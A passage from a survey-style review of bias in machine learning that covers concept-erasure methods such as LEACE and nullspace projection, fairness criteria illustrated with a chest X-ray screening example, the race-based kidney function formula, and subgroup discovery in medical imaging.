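These studies use two main methods to test whether a text model uses an attribute. The first changes a cue in the input, such as a name or dialect, and compares the outputs. This works even on closed models and measures the decision directly, but a cue usually conveys more than one piece of information. The Black women's names in Törnberg's study include Hattie and Mable, which suggest an older person, while the White women's names include Madison. A name can also suggest social class. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) therefore treats racial labels for names as shorthand for what the names signal, not as facts about anyone's race.

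Tests that change the name on a résumé can also miss a model's use of race. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* cites evidence that résumés still reveal demographic identity to models after identifying details are removed. If a model has already inferred race from the rest of a résumé, a different name may change its output little, and the model will look fair even though it is using race.

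The second method changes the model's internal representation, as Karvonen and Marks did. It is closer to the first section's definition of use and can cover several cues at once, but outside researchers can apply it only to open models. A direction calculated from names may also include the age and class those names suggest. If editing that direction has no effect, the model may still use information about race stored in another form.

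Karvonen and Marks combined the two methods in their test with colleges. The colleges differ in race, prestige and other ways, so changing the college alone could not show which difference the models had used. The researchers then edited the internal directions they had calculated from the separate artificial texts, which did not involve these colleges, and most of the gap disappeared. If the models had responded only to prestige, this edit should have made little difference.

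## Attempts to remove an attribute from a model

Karvonen and Marks reduced bias in simulated hiring by editing a model's internal representation. Their method is a form of concept erasure, which alters a representation so that nobody can read a chosen attribute from it. Researchers erase attributes to protect people from unequal treatment or loss of privacy, and to find out whether a model was using those attributes.

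### Early attempts with adversarial training

In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) trained one network to predict whether a tweet was positive or negative, and another to predict whether it had mentioned a different user. They wanted to hide the writer's race, which software had estimated from the writer's location and choice of words. The two racial groups were equally common, so guessing would be right 50 percent of the time. With no countermeasure, a new classifier trained on the networks' representations correctly identified race in 64.5 percent of tweets for the positive-or-negative task and 71.5 percent for the mention task.

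The researchers then used adversarial training. The adversary, the network that predicts race during training, ended at about 50 percent accuracy, as if the attribute were gone. But when they froze the encoder and trained a new classifier of the same design on the same tweets, it identified race correctly 56.0 and 63.1 percent of the time. This is probably because the encoder only has to make the current adversary fail at each point in training, which is easier than removing the information.

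Stronger adversaries helped only a little. With five adversaries, the fresh classifier still identified race 54.8 percent of the time in the first task, and with ten, the network could not learn its main task. Song and Shmatikov found the same problem with faces. An adversary's failure to detect an attribute is therefore not evidence that the attribute has been removed, and researchers now usually test with a classifier that took no part in the training.

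### Removing one direction at a time

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, left the encoder alone and edited its output. Their method, iterative nullspace projection, begins by training a linear classifier to predict the attribute. If w is the list of that classifier's weights, scaled to length 1, the method replaces each representation x with

x − (w · x) w,

which makes that classifier useless because its weighted sum is now always zero. Other weights may still work, so the researchers train a new classifier on the edited data, remove its direction too, and repeat until no linear classifier beats guessing.

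One test used word vectors, the lists of numbers that language software uses to represent words. At first, a linear classifier could separate words associated with men from words associated with women without error. After 35 rounds of removal, its accuracy was 49.3 percent, but a small nonlinear network could still separate the words with 85.0 percent accuracy.

Most of those rounds may have been unnecessary. In *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) got comparable protection by removing a single direction, the difference between the two groups' averages. This also disturbed the other relationships between words less than the repeated rounds did.

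### Exact linear erasure

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, explained why one direction can be enough and worked out the smallest edit that does the job. Their goal is a representation from which no linear formula predicts the attribute with a lower average loss than the best constant guess. For a 0-or-1 attribute, that guess might be the share of women in the data. They call such a representation linearly guarded, and they prove that these three statements are equivalent:

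- The representation is linearly guarded.
- Every group has the same average representation.
- Every entry of the representation has zero covariance with the attribute, meaning that the two have no tendency to rise or fall together in a straight line.

The proof assumes a convex loss, which most training methods use. With a convex loss, the average loss over several predictions is never lower than the loss for their average. If the groups have the same average representation, a linear formula's average prediction is the same for each group, so replacing all its predictions with that constant can't increase the loss. If the averages differ, adding a small linear term in the direction of the difference to the best constant prediction reduces the usual logarithmic loss.

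The link to covariance is a line of algebra. Let z be 1 for members of a group and 0 for everyone else, and let p be the group's share of the data. Then

Cov(xᵢ, z) = p · (average of xᵢ in the group − average of xᵢ overall),

which is zero exactly when the two averages match.

Many edits make the averages match. LEACE is the one that changes the representation least, measured by average squared distance:

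r(x) = x − W⁺ P W (x − μ).

Here μ is the overall average. W stretches and rotates the data until it varies equally in every direction, P keeps only the part that covaries with the attribute, and W⁺ reverses the stretching. The formula then subtracts this part from x. For an attribute with two values it simplifies to

r(x) = x − c · [cᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)] / [cᵀ Σ⁻¹ c],

where c lists the covariance of each entry with the attribute, and Σ is the table of covariances among the entries themselves.

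Belrose and colleagues give an example with four points, shown here as four people in two groups. The average point is (0, 1) in group A and (0, −1) in group B, so only the second coordinate covaries with the group.

| Person | Group | Original | Second entry set to zero | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | (1, 2) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| 2 | B | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| 3 | A | (−1, 0) | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) |
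| 4 | B | (−1, −2) | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) |

Coding group A as +1 and group B as −1 gives c = (0, 1). The first entry has variance 1, the second has variance 2, and their covariance is 1. With these values the fraction in the formula works out to x₂ − x₁, so

r(x) = (x₁, x₂ − (x₂ − x₁)) = (x₁, x₁).

Both edits hide the group completely, since each person in A now has the same values as someone in B. Setting the second entry to zero moves the points by an average squared distance of 2, while LEACE moves them by 1. LEACE changes the points less because the first entry contains no information about the group but helps predict the second, so the formula can replace the second entry with a prediction instead of a zero.

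### What equal averages leave behind

Suppose that half of group A has the value −1 and half has +1, while everyone in group B has the value 0. Both groups average 0, so the covariance between value and group is 0 and LEACE changes nothing. But a classifier that uses the absolute value, which is 1 in group A and 0 in group B, can still place everyone correctly. Even a cut-off at −0.5 would place 75 percent of people correctly if the groups were equally large. This doesn't contradict the proof, which concerns convex losses, not accuracy. A linear probe trained in the usual way would give everyone the same probability of being in group A.

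Removing nonlinear information is much harder. Belrose and colleagues note that earlier methods for erasing one kind of nonlinear pattern failed to protect against other kinds. They conjecture that no practical method can stop every classifier from recovering the attribute without damaging the data, unless researchers know in detail how the data arose.

Two groups can also have equal averages across a whole dataset but differ within parts of it. Belrose and colleagues erased gender from a language model's representations of short biographies and used a linear classifier to predict each person's profession. Its accuracy fell from 79.3 to 77.3 percent. The typical gap between the shares of men and women in a profession whom it classified correctly fell from 0.198 to 0.084. But when the researchers retrained the classifier on the edited representations, accuracy recovered to 78.1 percent and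 the gap rose to 0.158. Ravfogel and colleagues had pointed out a possible cause. A classifier may still be able to predict gender within one profession, such as nursing, even if none can predict it across all the biographies.

### Erasure as a test of use

If a model relies on a property, erasing that property should make its predictions worse. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) used this idea to test BERT, a language model that represents each word with 768 numbers. They erased grammatical properties by iterative nullspace projection, passed the edited representation to BERT's word-prediction layer, and counted how often it still predicted the right word. Before any erasure, it was right 94 percent of the time.

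Any large edit can harm a model, so they also removed the same number of random directions:

| Property erased | Probe accuracy before | Directions removed | Words right after erasure | Words right after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of a phrase | 83% | 22 | 94% | 94% |
| Type of name (person, place and so on) | 94% | 133 | 83% | 93% |
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 92% | 264 | 62% | 90% |
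| Grammatical role, 41 classes | 76% | 738 | 7% | 12% |

Across the six properties tested, probe accuracy had no significant correlation with the damage from erasure. A probe could identify the ends of phrases well, but erasing that information did not harm the model. Erasing part of speech damaged it a great deal. The result for grammatical role is weak evidence, because removing any 738 of the 768 directions ruins the model.

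The estimated damage also depends on the erasure method. When Belrose and colleagues repeated the part-of-speech test, nullspace projection had removed 360 dimensions after 20 rounds without finishing, while LEACE removed 17. Nullspace projection did the most harm in BERT's sixth layer and LEACE in the eleventh, so the choice of method affects conclusions about where BERT uses part of speech. In a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, erasing part of speech from every layer raised the prediction error from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte with LEACE and to 3.24 with a cruder linear method.

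The test's main flaw remains even with a precise eraser, because erasing one property also damages information about whatever correlates with it. Fluid around the lungs becomes more common with age, so equalizing the average representations of old and young patients must alter the information about fluid. A disease model could therefore get worse after age is erased, even if it had never used age.

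Elazar and colleagues tried to check whether erasing a property from BERT also removed other information by giving the property back as an extra input and retraining the last layer. Accuracy recovered fully for part of speech but reached only 74 percent for grammatical role, so erasing grammatical role must have removed other information too. They acknowledge that even full recovery is not conclusive, because the retrained layer may have learned to make up for other losses.

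### When the attribute and the target overlap

*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured this damage on 19,237 chest X-rays from a New Zealand hospital. The target was a collapsed lung, and the attribute was a chest tube, which doctors insert to treat the condition and which reveals a patient's medical history. About 88 percent of the images with a tube showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11 percent of those without one.

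LEACE gives every linear score the same average on images with and without a tube. Suppose a collapsed lung raises the score by d points on average in both groups. Without erasure, images with tubes would score (0.88 − 0.11)d = 0.77d higher on average, because more of them show the condition. To cancel that difference, the edited score must be 0.77d lower for an image with a tube than for an image without one that has the same diagnosis. A classifier that uses the edited score will therefore tend to miss collapsed lungs in patients who have already been treated.

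The results matched this prediction. After LEACE, a linear classifier's AUC for collapsed lungs fell from 0.907 to 0.731, and treated cases became harder to detect than untreated ones. A nonlinear classifier's AUC fell only from 0.918 to 0.897. The tube could still be detected with an AUC of 0.804, down from 0.934. Some of that comes from the diagnosis itself, but the AUC was still 0.771 when He and colleagues compared only patients with the same diagnosis.

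They propose removing the tube's signal separately among patients with and without a collapsed lung, while keeping the part that follows from the diagnosis. This restored the linear classifier's AUC to 0.865, with about as much leakage within each diagnosis as LEACE. The method helps mainly when the attribute and target are closely related. In tests on 85 pairs of facial attributes, most of them weakly related, LEACE had reduced a linear classifier's AUC by less than 0.02 on average, so there was little to recover.

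The linear subtraction that Kim and colleagues used on chest X-ray encoders made the leak worse. In the New Zealand data, it raised a nonlinear attacker's AUC within each diagnosis by 0.066 to 0.142 compared with no erasure. The edit depends on each image's tube label, which may be why it leaves information about that label behind.

### Erasing age, race and sex from chest X-ray encoders

Askari and Golnari applied LEACE to two medical image encoders, BiomedCLIP and RAD-DINO, using X-rays from CheXpert. They erased age, race and sex together, then trained new probes. These are the AUCs before and after:

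| Encoder and attribute | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|
| BiomedCLIP, age | 0.746 → 0.442 | 0.820 → 0.561 |
| BiomedCLIP, race | 0.704 → 0.512 | 0.683 → 0.591 |
| BiomedCLIP, sex | 0.893 → 0.564 | 0.914 → 0.794 |
| RAD-DINO, age | 0.872 → 0.511 | 0.853 → 0.692 |
| RAD-DINO, race | 0.802 → 0.541 | 0.804 → 0.666 |
| RAD-DINO, sex | 0.998 → 0.683 | 0.998 → 0.994 |

The nonlinear probe identified sex from RAD-DINO almost as well as before. The linear probe also identified sex better than chance, although LEACE should prevent this on the data used to fit it. Askari and Golnari suggest that the mismatch arose because they fitted LEACE to single images but gave the probes each patient's average.

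They also trained small nonlinear disease classifiers on the original and the erased representations, and compared how often each misclassified sick patients as healthy. With BiomedCLIP's original representations, this error rate was 16.7 percentage points higher for patients under 40 than for the largest age group. Erasure reduced the gap to 5.4 points. With RAD-DINO, the gap fell from 13.6 to 10.1 points. The average AUC for disease dropped by only about 0.02 with BiomedCLIP and 0.01 with RAD-DINO.

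This is evidence that the classifiers had used information about age, or something closely tied to it. That use would count as a shortcut under Brown and colleagues' working test. But Askari and Golnari erased three attributes at once, so they can't attribute the change to age alone. Erasing age also removes some information about the diseases of old age. They retrained the classifiers and chose new cut-offs after the erasure, and changing the cut-off alone can change an error gap. They report no comparison with random erasure, and they based their uncertainty ranges on three training runs. The data come from one hospital, and reductions in error gaps often don't carry over to other hospitals.

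The result for race is inconclusive. The gap between Black and White patients fell from 9.5 to 4.4 points with BiomedCLIP, but the uncertainty range for the change included zero. With RAD-DINO, it fell only from 10.6 to 9.6. For sex, the gap was close to zero before and after erasure, even though RAD-DINO encodes sex almost perfectly. Erasure also moved some errors to other patients. With BiomedCLIP, patients aged 80 and over went from 2.7 points below the largest age group to 3.5 points above it.

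Erasing demographics did not make it harder for an attacker to tell whether a particular patient's images were in the training data, which could reveal that the person was treated at a certain hospital. For the nonlinear classifier on RAD-DINO, the AUC of such an attack was 0.907 before erasure and 0.913 after. Replacing that classifier with a linear one lowered the AUC to 0.694 without reducing diagnostic accuracy.

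### Distorting and cropping the images

Some milder methods change the images instead of the representation, and work without records of anyone's race or sex. In *Drop the shortcuts*, Wang, Kuo and colleagues (2024) randomly rotated, slanted, shrank and warped chest X-rays from MIMIC-CXR. The distortions were severe, with rotations of up to 90 degrees and some images shrunk to 40 percent of their size.

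Networks trained directly to recognize race did worse on the distorted images, with the AUC falling from 0.954 to 0.826 for Black patients and from 0.937 to 0.712 for Asian patients. Sex remained almost perfectly identifiable, with an AUC of 0.986, down from 0.992. Disease models trained on distorted images also encoded less demographic information, and their average AUC for ten findings fell from 0.744 to 0.724.

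Wang and colleagues report that this training reduced the difference in error rate between racial groups by 5 percent, between age groups by 14 percent and between the sexes by 22 percent. These are relative reductions, and some of the gaps were already small. The racial gap fell from 0.055 to 0.052 and the gap between the sexes from 0.027 to 0.021, with uncertainty ranges that overlap almost completely. Some other gaps grew, including the difference in AUC between age groups, which rose from 0.114 to 0.125. The evidence that distortion hides race is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it makes diagnosis fairer.

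Sutariya and Petersen tested gentler changes on models that already had several precautions against bias. They trained the models on MIMIC-CXR and tested them on CheXpert:

| Preparation of the image | AUC for race | AUC for disease | Difference in disease AUC between racial groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.623 | 0.742 | 0.078 |
| Cropped to a box around the lungs | 0.593 | 0.738 | 0.068 |
| Everything outside the lungs blacked out | 0.566 | 0.696 | 0.079 |
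| Local contrast evened out | 0.624 | 0.738 | 0.071 |

Blacking out everything but the lungs hid race best, but it harmed diagnosis and did not reduce the difference between racial groups. Evening out the contrast reduced that difference slightly but did not hide race at all. Cropping had the best balance on CheXpert, but on new patients from MIMIC-CXR it neither hid race nor narrowed the difference, which went from 0.033 to 0.035.

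## Ways to state what a model may rely on

Before engineers remove an attribute from a model, someone has to decide what the model may rely on. There are five main kinds of rule. A rule can withhold the attribute from the model, keep it out of the model's representation, stop it from influencing the output, require equal results across groups, or restrict the model to a list of approved grounds.

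To compare them, suppose a clinic uses a model to screen chest X-rays for a lung disease and offers a follow-up scan to everyone the model flags. The clinic screens 1,000 people from group A, of whom 100 are ill, and 1,000 from group B, of whom 200 are ill. The disease is more common in group B partly because its members more often work in dusty places. In the formulas below, G is the group, x is everything the model receives, z is the representation, y is the true diagnosis and ŷ is the model's decision.

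### Withholding the attribute

The simplest rule is that the model computes its prediction, ŷ = f(x), from inputs x that do not include the attribute G. An inspector can check this by reading the list of inputs. The rule fails because other inputs can act as proxies for G, as the first section explained.

*Certifying and removing disparate impact* (2014) proposes a stricter check, which is to try to predict the withheld attribute from the remaining data. The score is the balanced error rate, the average of the error rates in the two groups, which is 50 percent for guessing. The paper connects this score to disparate impact, a legal idea that it measures by whether one group's selection rate is below 80 percent of the other's. Suppose a decision selects a share β of the disadvantaged group and fails this test. Anyone can then predict group membership from the decisions alone, by guessing that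 everyone selected belongs to the favored group. The guess is wrong for β of the disadvantaged group and for less than 1 − β/0.8 of the favored one, so the balanced error rate is below

½ − β/8.

If β is 40 percent, for example, the limit is 45 percent. So if no method can predict the group from the data with a balanced error rate below 45 percent, any decision based on those data that selects 40 percent of the disadvantaged group passes the test.

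This check detects information about the group in a model's decisions, so a model can fail it without making any mistakes. A perfect model in the clinic would flag 10 percent of group A and 20 percent of group B. Group A would then get follow-up scans at half the rate of group B, which is below the 80 percent threshold.

### Keeping the attribute out of the representation

A stronger rule requires z to be statistically independent of G, so that p(z | G) = p(z). Engineers try to achieve this with erasure and test for it with probes. A model that passes this test on one hospital's images may still fail it on another's.

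Petersen, Ferrante and colleagues (2023), in *Are demographically invariant models and representations in medical imaging fair?*, explain why this rule can harm patients. The model computes its decision from z, so if z is independent of the group, the decision is too, and the model flags the same share of each group. Suppose the clinic's model flags 150 people in each. Only 100 people in group A are ill, so at least 50 healthy people get a false alarm. In group B, 200 are ill, so the model misses at least 50. Flagging a different share doesn't help, because the two groups' error rates always add up to at least the difference in prevalence, which is 10 percentage points here. So a model that made no errors would break the rule. The problem grows when a model predicts many diseases at once, because the correct diagnoses reveal more about which group a patient belongs to.

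A weaker version requires z to be independent of G only among people with the same diagnosis. The model can then flag more people in group B, and its error rates are equal across groups. But a diagnosis covers both mild and advanced cases. If ill members of group B tend to arrive with more advanced disease, the encoder has to give some mild cases from group A the same representation as advanced cases from group B. Petersen and colleagues point out that a rule meant to ensure equal treatment can therefore require a model to treat similar patients differently. This rule also generally prevents risk scores from being accurate for both groups, so a score of 30 percent would mean a different risk in each.

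### Blocking the attribute's influence

Counterfactual fairness requires the decision to stay the same if the person had belonged to the other group:

f(x_A) = f(x_B),

where x_A and x_B are the inputs that the same person would have produced as a member of each group. Researchers test a rough version of this when they change the name on a résumé or redraw an X-ray as if the patient were of another race. Petersen and colleagues think this rule is closer to people's real concern, which is that patients with similar bodies might get different predictions because of their group.

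It is hard to decide what else would have been different. A member of group A might have done dustier work as a member of group B and had more damaged lungs. If that damage counts as part of the change, the model has to ignore a sign of disease. Sex raises the same problem, since it affects the shape of the torso, the size of organs and the way some diseases appear. Changing all of these would turn a woman's X-ray into a typical man's. The rule would then have the same drawbacks as making z independent of sex within each diagnosis.

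Path-specific fairness is an attempt to solve this with a diagram of causes that marks which routes from the group to the decision are allowed and which are blocked. The clinic could allow "group → dusty work → lung damage → flag" but block "group → portable X-ray machine → flag." An auditor would check this by altering the traces of the machine in an image, leaving the lungs unchanged, and seeing whether the decision changed. The result depends on the accuracy of the diagram, which may omit a cause that nobody recorded. In 2023, Petersen and colleagues knew of no work that had applied path-specific fairness to medical images.

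### Requiring equal results

Another kind of rule requires a model's results to be equal across groups, regardless of how the model works. To check this, an auditor needs test cases with known diagnoses and known groups. But "equal" can mean several things, and they often conflict.

Suppose the clinic's model flags 100 people in group A, of whom 80 are ill, and 200 in group B, of whom 160 are ill.

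| Measure | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of everyone who is flagged | 10% | 20% |
| Share of flagged people who are ill | 80% | 80% |
| Share of ill people who are missed | 20% | 20% |
| Share of healthy people who are flagged (false positive rate) | 2.2% | 5% |

The model is equally reliable for both groups by the two middle measures. But it wrongly flags 20 of the 900 healthy people in group A and 40 of the 800 in group B, so a healthy person in group B is more than twice as likely to be wrongly flagged.

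Better engineering could reduce these errors, but it could not make all three error measures equal unless the model were perfect. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, shows why with a formula. If p is the prevalence, v the share of flagged people who are ill and m the share of ill people who are missed, then

false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × (1 − m).

The false positive rate is 0.1/0.9 × 0.2/0.8 × 0.8 = 0.022 for group A and 0.2/0.8 × 0.2/0.8 × 0.8 = 0.05 for group B. When v and m are the same in both groups, groups with different prevalence must have different false positive rates. The clinic could raise group A's rate to 5 percent while still missing 20 percent of ill people, but it would then flag 125 people in group A, of whom only 64 percent would be ill, compared with 80 percent in group B.

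Chouldechova derived the formula to explain a dispute about COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate whether defendants will reoffend. The news organization ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as White defendants to have been rated high risk. The program's developer replied that defendants rated high risk reoffended at similar rates regardless of race. Both were right, but the two kinds of equality could not both hold because 51 percent of Black defendants and 39 percent of White defendants in the data reoffended.

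False positive rates can also be equal without helping anyone. For example, the clinic could equalize them by flagging 25 more healthy people in group A. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) warns that a false positive rate also depends on who is in the group. If the clinic screened another 1,000 people from group B who were so obviously healthy that the model flagged none of them, the group's false positive rate would fall from 5 to 2.2 percent, even though the same 40 people would still get false alarms.

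A model's error rates also don't determine what happens to people when a human makes the final decision. In *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning*, Grote and Keeling (2022) argue that patients have grounds for complaint only if the final decision is unfair. They describe an experiment in which people judged Black defendants more harshly than White defendants with the same risk score.

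### Allowing only listed grounds

A designer can instead list what the model may use. If m₁ to m_k are the approved measurements, then

ŷ = f(m₁, …, m_k),

and two people with the same measurements always get the same decision. The clinic's list might contain the size of any shadow on the lungs, a breathing test and years of dusty work. An auditor can check that the formula receives nothing else.

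A listed measurement can still carry information about the group, as years of dusty work would in this example. If a neural network measures the shadow, its measurements may also be systematically too high or too low for one group. The list itself can include something that should not count, or leave out something that matters more for some patients than for others. Medicine has well-documented examples of both errors, the first involving kidneys and the second knees.

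### The case for using personal attributes

Age and sex are risk factors for many diseases, and a model that ignores them can harm patients. Brown and colleagues found that reducing the age information in a model that detects fluid around the lungs made the model slightly fairer but worsened its overall performance.

Suppose an X-ray at the clinic shows a faint shadow that is four times as common in ill people as in healthy ones. In group A, the shadow raises the odds of illness from 1 to 9 to 4 to 9, a probability of 31 percent. In group B, it raises them from 1 to 4 to even odds, or 50 percent. A model that can't distinguish the groups would give everyone with the shadow a probability of 41 percent. If the clinic scans only people above 45 percent, it sends home everyone in group B with this shadow, and half of them are ill.

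Petersen and colleagues suggest that an attribute a model learns by itself may be better than the category in a patient's record. The model could learn only the aspects of sex or ethnicity that matter for the disease, and treat them as matters of degree. That might help patients who don't fit the usual categories, such as people of mixed race. Petersen and colleagues call this a "highly idealized view", and it is not yet known whether real models learn this way.

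### The case against, and the kidney formula

The main objection is that a group label often stands in for something else. If dusty work explains the whole difference between groups A and B, a model that uses group membership overestimates the risk of everyone in group B who has never done such work. Work history would be a better input. The data may also reflect past neglect. If doctors had missed half the cases in group B, the records would show a prevalence of 10 percent in both groups, and a model trained on those records would repeat the doctors' mistake.

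The best-known case is the formula doctors use to estimate how well a patient's kidneys filter blood. It is based on the level of creatinine, a waste product. In 1999, researchers modified it to give Black patients a higher result than other patients with the same creatinine, age and sex. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *An effort to remedy harm from a race-based kidney test* (2026), the change rested on studies with few Black participants and a false theory about racial differences in creatinine. The change made Black patients' kidneys look healthier than they were, which delayed diagnoses and transplant referrals.

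Doctors disagreed about removing race from the kidney function formula. According to *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation*, some called removal an unscientific concession to activists, while others thought it unscientific to reduce race to a yes-or-no entry. MDedge, a medical news site, reported that Levey and other kidney specialists urged caution in 2020. They suggested telling patients that the formula used race and carefully using cystatin C, another substance in the blood that reflects kidney function. In 2021, a task force of the two main American kidney organizations recommended a formula without race.

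Since July 27, 2022, the national transplant network has banned kidney function formulas that include race. Patients can start to accumulate waiting time for a kidney when their estimated function falls to 20 milliliters per minute. Suppose the race adjustment raised a Black patient's result by 16 percent, from 18 to 20.9. That patient could not yet accumulate waiting time, although a non-Black patient with the same unadjusted result could. Since January 5, 2023, the network has let hospitals correct this by documenting the old test and backdating the patient's waiting time, according to SRTR, the national registry of transplant recipients.

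Rohan Khazanchi's team studied the effects using transplant records from January 2022 to June 2025. More than 21,000 Black candidates received credit, typically 1.7 years, and 7,484 of them had received a kidney by the end of the study. The transplant rate for Black patients rose by 5.3 per 1,000 listings right after the policy began, then leveled off. The rate for other patients did not change significantly, and White patients still had the highest rate. According to Mass General Brigham's *National Policy to Remedy Harms of Race-Based Kidney Function Estimation*, the increase appeared both in patients who joined the list before starting dialysis and in those who joined afterward.

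Fewer than one in three Black candidates received any credit for lost time. Khazanchi suggests that some had no diagnosis until their kidneys failed, and that some hospitals lacked the staff to search years of old records. The study shows that many patients had lost more than a year because of the old adjustment. It measures the effect of returning that time, so it doesn't show that the new formula is more accurate.

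Removing race could also harm some patients. Doctors use the same estimate to set doses of cancer drugs, and a lower result can lead to a smaller dose or exclude a patient from treatment. *Update on the Assessment of GFR in Patients with Cancer* describes a simulation with 340 Black patients and ten drugs. Deleting race from a 2009 version of the formula raised the number of patients who would be ineligible or need a changed dose by 61 to 163 percent, depending on the drug. The simulation did not test the 2021 formula, which researchers had recalculated without race instead of just deleting the adjustment. It also cannot show whether the lower doses would have been wrong.

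Medical opinion has continued to move away from using race. In a statement from the National Kidney Foundation (2026), a coalition of pharmacy organizations recommended the 2021 formula for decisions about medication too. KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026) reports that a growing number of medical specialties have abandoned tools based on race.

The kidney formula had an explicit term for race, so doctors could find and remove it. A neural network trained on records from the same period could learn a similar adjustment without being given race as an input, and nobody could simply delete that adjustment.

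### When patients' reports replaced doctors' grades

The knee example complicates the case against using personal attributes. Black patients in the United States report more knee pain than other patients, even when radiologists grade their X-rays as equally bad. The extra pain may come from outside the knee, for example from stress, or the grades may miss something. Radiologists use the Kellgren–Lawrence grade, a scale that researchers developed decades ago with White British patients.

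In a 2021 study that Grote and Keeling discuss, Pierson and colleagues trained a network on 25,049 knee X-rays to predict the pain that patients reported, and tested it on 1,295 other patients. The gap in pain between Black patients and others was 10.6 points on a 100-point scale. It fell to 9.7 points when they compared patients with the same grade from a radiologist, and to 6.1 when they compared patients with the same network score. The network therefore accounted for 43 percent of the gap and the grades for 9 percent, which suggests that much of the unexplained pain has a cause inside the knee.

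This reasoning could fail if the network recognized race and predicted more pain for Black patients because of it, since its score would then account for part of the gap without reflecting anything in the knee. Pierson and colleagues found that the network predicted pain better than the grades even within racial groups, so it had learned more than race. They got stronger evidence by training a network on data that included no Black patients. That network could not have learned that Black patients report more pain, but its score still accounted for 2.3 times as much of the gap as the grades did. With diverse training data, the figure averaged 4.9 times. Neither the network nor the grades predict an individual's pain well. The network explained 16 percent of the variation between knees and the grades 10 percent, and nobody knows which features of the knee the network used.

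Some of the rules would have prevented this result. A list of approved grounds containing only the radiologists' grades would have preserved the gap. A ban on encoding race would have forced the network to predict the same distribution of pain for Black patients as for everyone else, even though their pain was worse. Grote and Keeling argue that clinics may use an algorithm that works better for a disadvantaged group, as long as the final decisions are fair. They assume for the sake of argument that the knee network is such an algorithm, but the study did not establish this.

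The kidney and knee cases are compatible. In both, doctors had relied on a standard measure that understated Black patients' illness. Removing race corrected the kidney measure, and training on a better target improved on the knee measure. Whether a model should use an attribute therefore depends on what the attribute adds once the model has good measurements of the disease and its causes. Age and sex often add a lot. The evidence so far gives less reason to use race. Brown and colleagues' results for enlarged hearts also suggest this, since some models with a smaller racial gap were just as accurate.

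### Attributes that nobody thought to check

Under all five kinds of rule, designers can forbid only the attributes they have thought of, and can check only those for which they have labels. Nobody can withhold, probe for or swap an attribute without first naming it, and comparing results across groups requires knowing who belongs to which. The same limit applies to a list of approved grounds, even though it excludes everything else. A listed measurement may carry information about some other attribute, and an auditor needs a name and labels for that attribute to find out.

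Demographic labels are often missing. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of medical AI devices approved in the United States. Fewer than 4 percent of the devices came with information on race or ethnicity, and fewer than 19 percent with information on age groups.

Bissoto and colleagues tested a way to search for groups without labels. They trained a model to detect enlarged hearts on a collection of 223,228 chest X-rays, then described each test image by the model's prediction and by features from a general-purpose image model. An algorithm sorted the images into 15 groups by similarity. The model's accuracy ranged from 61 to 92 percent across these groups, compared with 80 to 94 percent across groups defined by recorded facts such as the patient's age, race and position.

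Part of this wider range comes from the method itself, because the algorithm uses the model's predictions and can group images that received high scores. In the group with the lowest accuracy, the model labeled almost every image positive. It found 98 percent of the enlarged hearts but correctly labeled only 2 percent of the other images negative, so its accuracy of 61 percent was close to the share of images that showed the condition. A group like this shows that the model makes false alarms, which an ordinary error count would also show.

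Other groups were more informative. One consisted mostly of images that showed medical devices and came from patients who needed an interpreter, a combination few designers would think to check. The model found 37 percent of enlarged hearts in this group, compared with 47 percent overall. Two more groups also contained many devices and looked alike in the records, but the model found 39 percent of enlarged hearts in one and 15 percent in the other. The 39 percent figure is uncertain by 18 points either way. None of the more than 80 recorded factors explained the difference, so a radiologist would have to look at the images to find what the two groups have in common.

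*AIA²* (2026) applies a similar idea to text. It represents each text as a combined list of numbers, [z, α·p], where z encodes the text's content, p is the model's predictions, and α sets how much the predictions count. It then clusters the texts using these lists, so texts in the same cluster tend to have both related content and similar predictions. The automated search for hidden influences on hiring and loan decisions, described earlier, instead uses a language model to suggest what to test.

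*Beyond Metadata* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) addresses the easier problem of attributes that designers can name but have not recorded. Its method, CAPRA, learns from a small labeled set to estimate properties such as age band, sex and image quality from the image. It then uses these estimates to find where a model fails and to retrain it. CAPRA therefore infers personal attributes deliberately, to check for unfairness.

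Li and colleagues combined CAPRA with five existing training methods on images of eyes, skin and chests. Accuracy for the worst-served group rose in 14 of the 15 combinations, in one case from 67 to 79 percent. Average accuracy across diagnoses fell in four of them. On chest X-rays, the best result for the worst-served group, 78 percent, came from a method without CAPRA, and adding CAPRA lowered it to 75 percent.

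Nobody has a complete list of the groups these searches should find, so it is hard to know how much any of them miss. Researchers can plant a known flaw in a dataset and see whether a method detects it, but *GH-ESD* (2025) points out that existing benchmarks mostly use simplified cases. One, Waterbirds, tests whether a model identifies birds by the background instead of the bird. A method that finds such an obvious pattern may still overlook a faint one in an X-ray.

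## Legal rules on inferred attributes

Lawmakers and courts have tried most of the kinds of rules described in the last section. One of the best-documented cases concerns housing ads on Facebook. The US government required the company to limit the differences between the people eligible to see an ad and the people who actually saw it, but did not ban any particular input to its ad delivery algorithm.

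### Job and housing ads on Facebook

An advertiser on Facebook chooses an audience, but the platform decides which people in that audience see the ad. Whenever someone's screen has room for an ad, the platform holds an automatic auction. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the score that decides it as

total value = bid × estimated action rate + ad quality.

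The estimated action rate is a model's prediction of how likely a person is to click on an ad or take another action the advertiser wants. The model can therefore steer the ad toward one group even if the advertiser targeted everyone.

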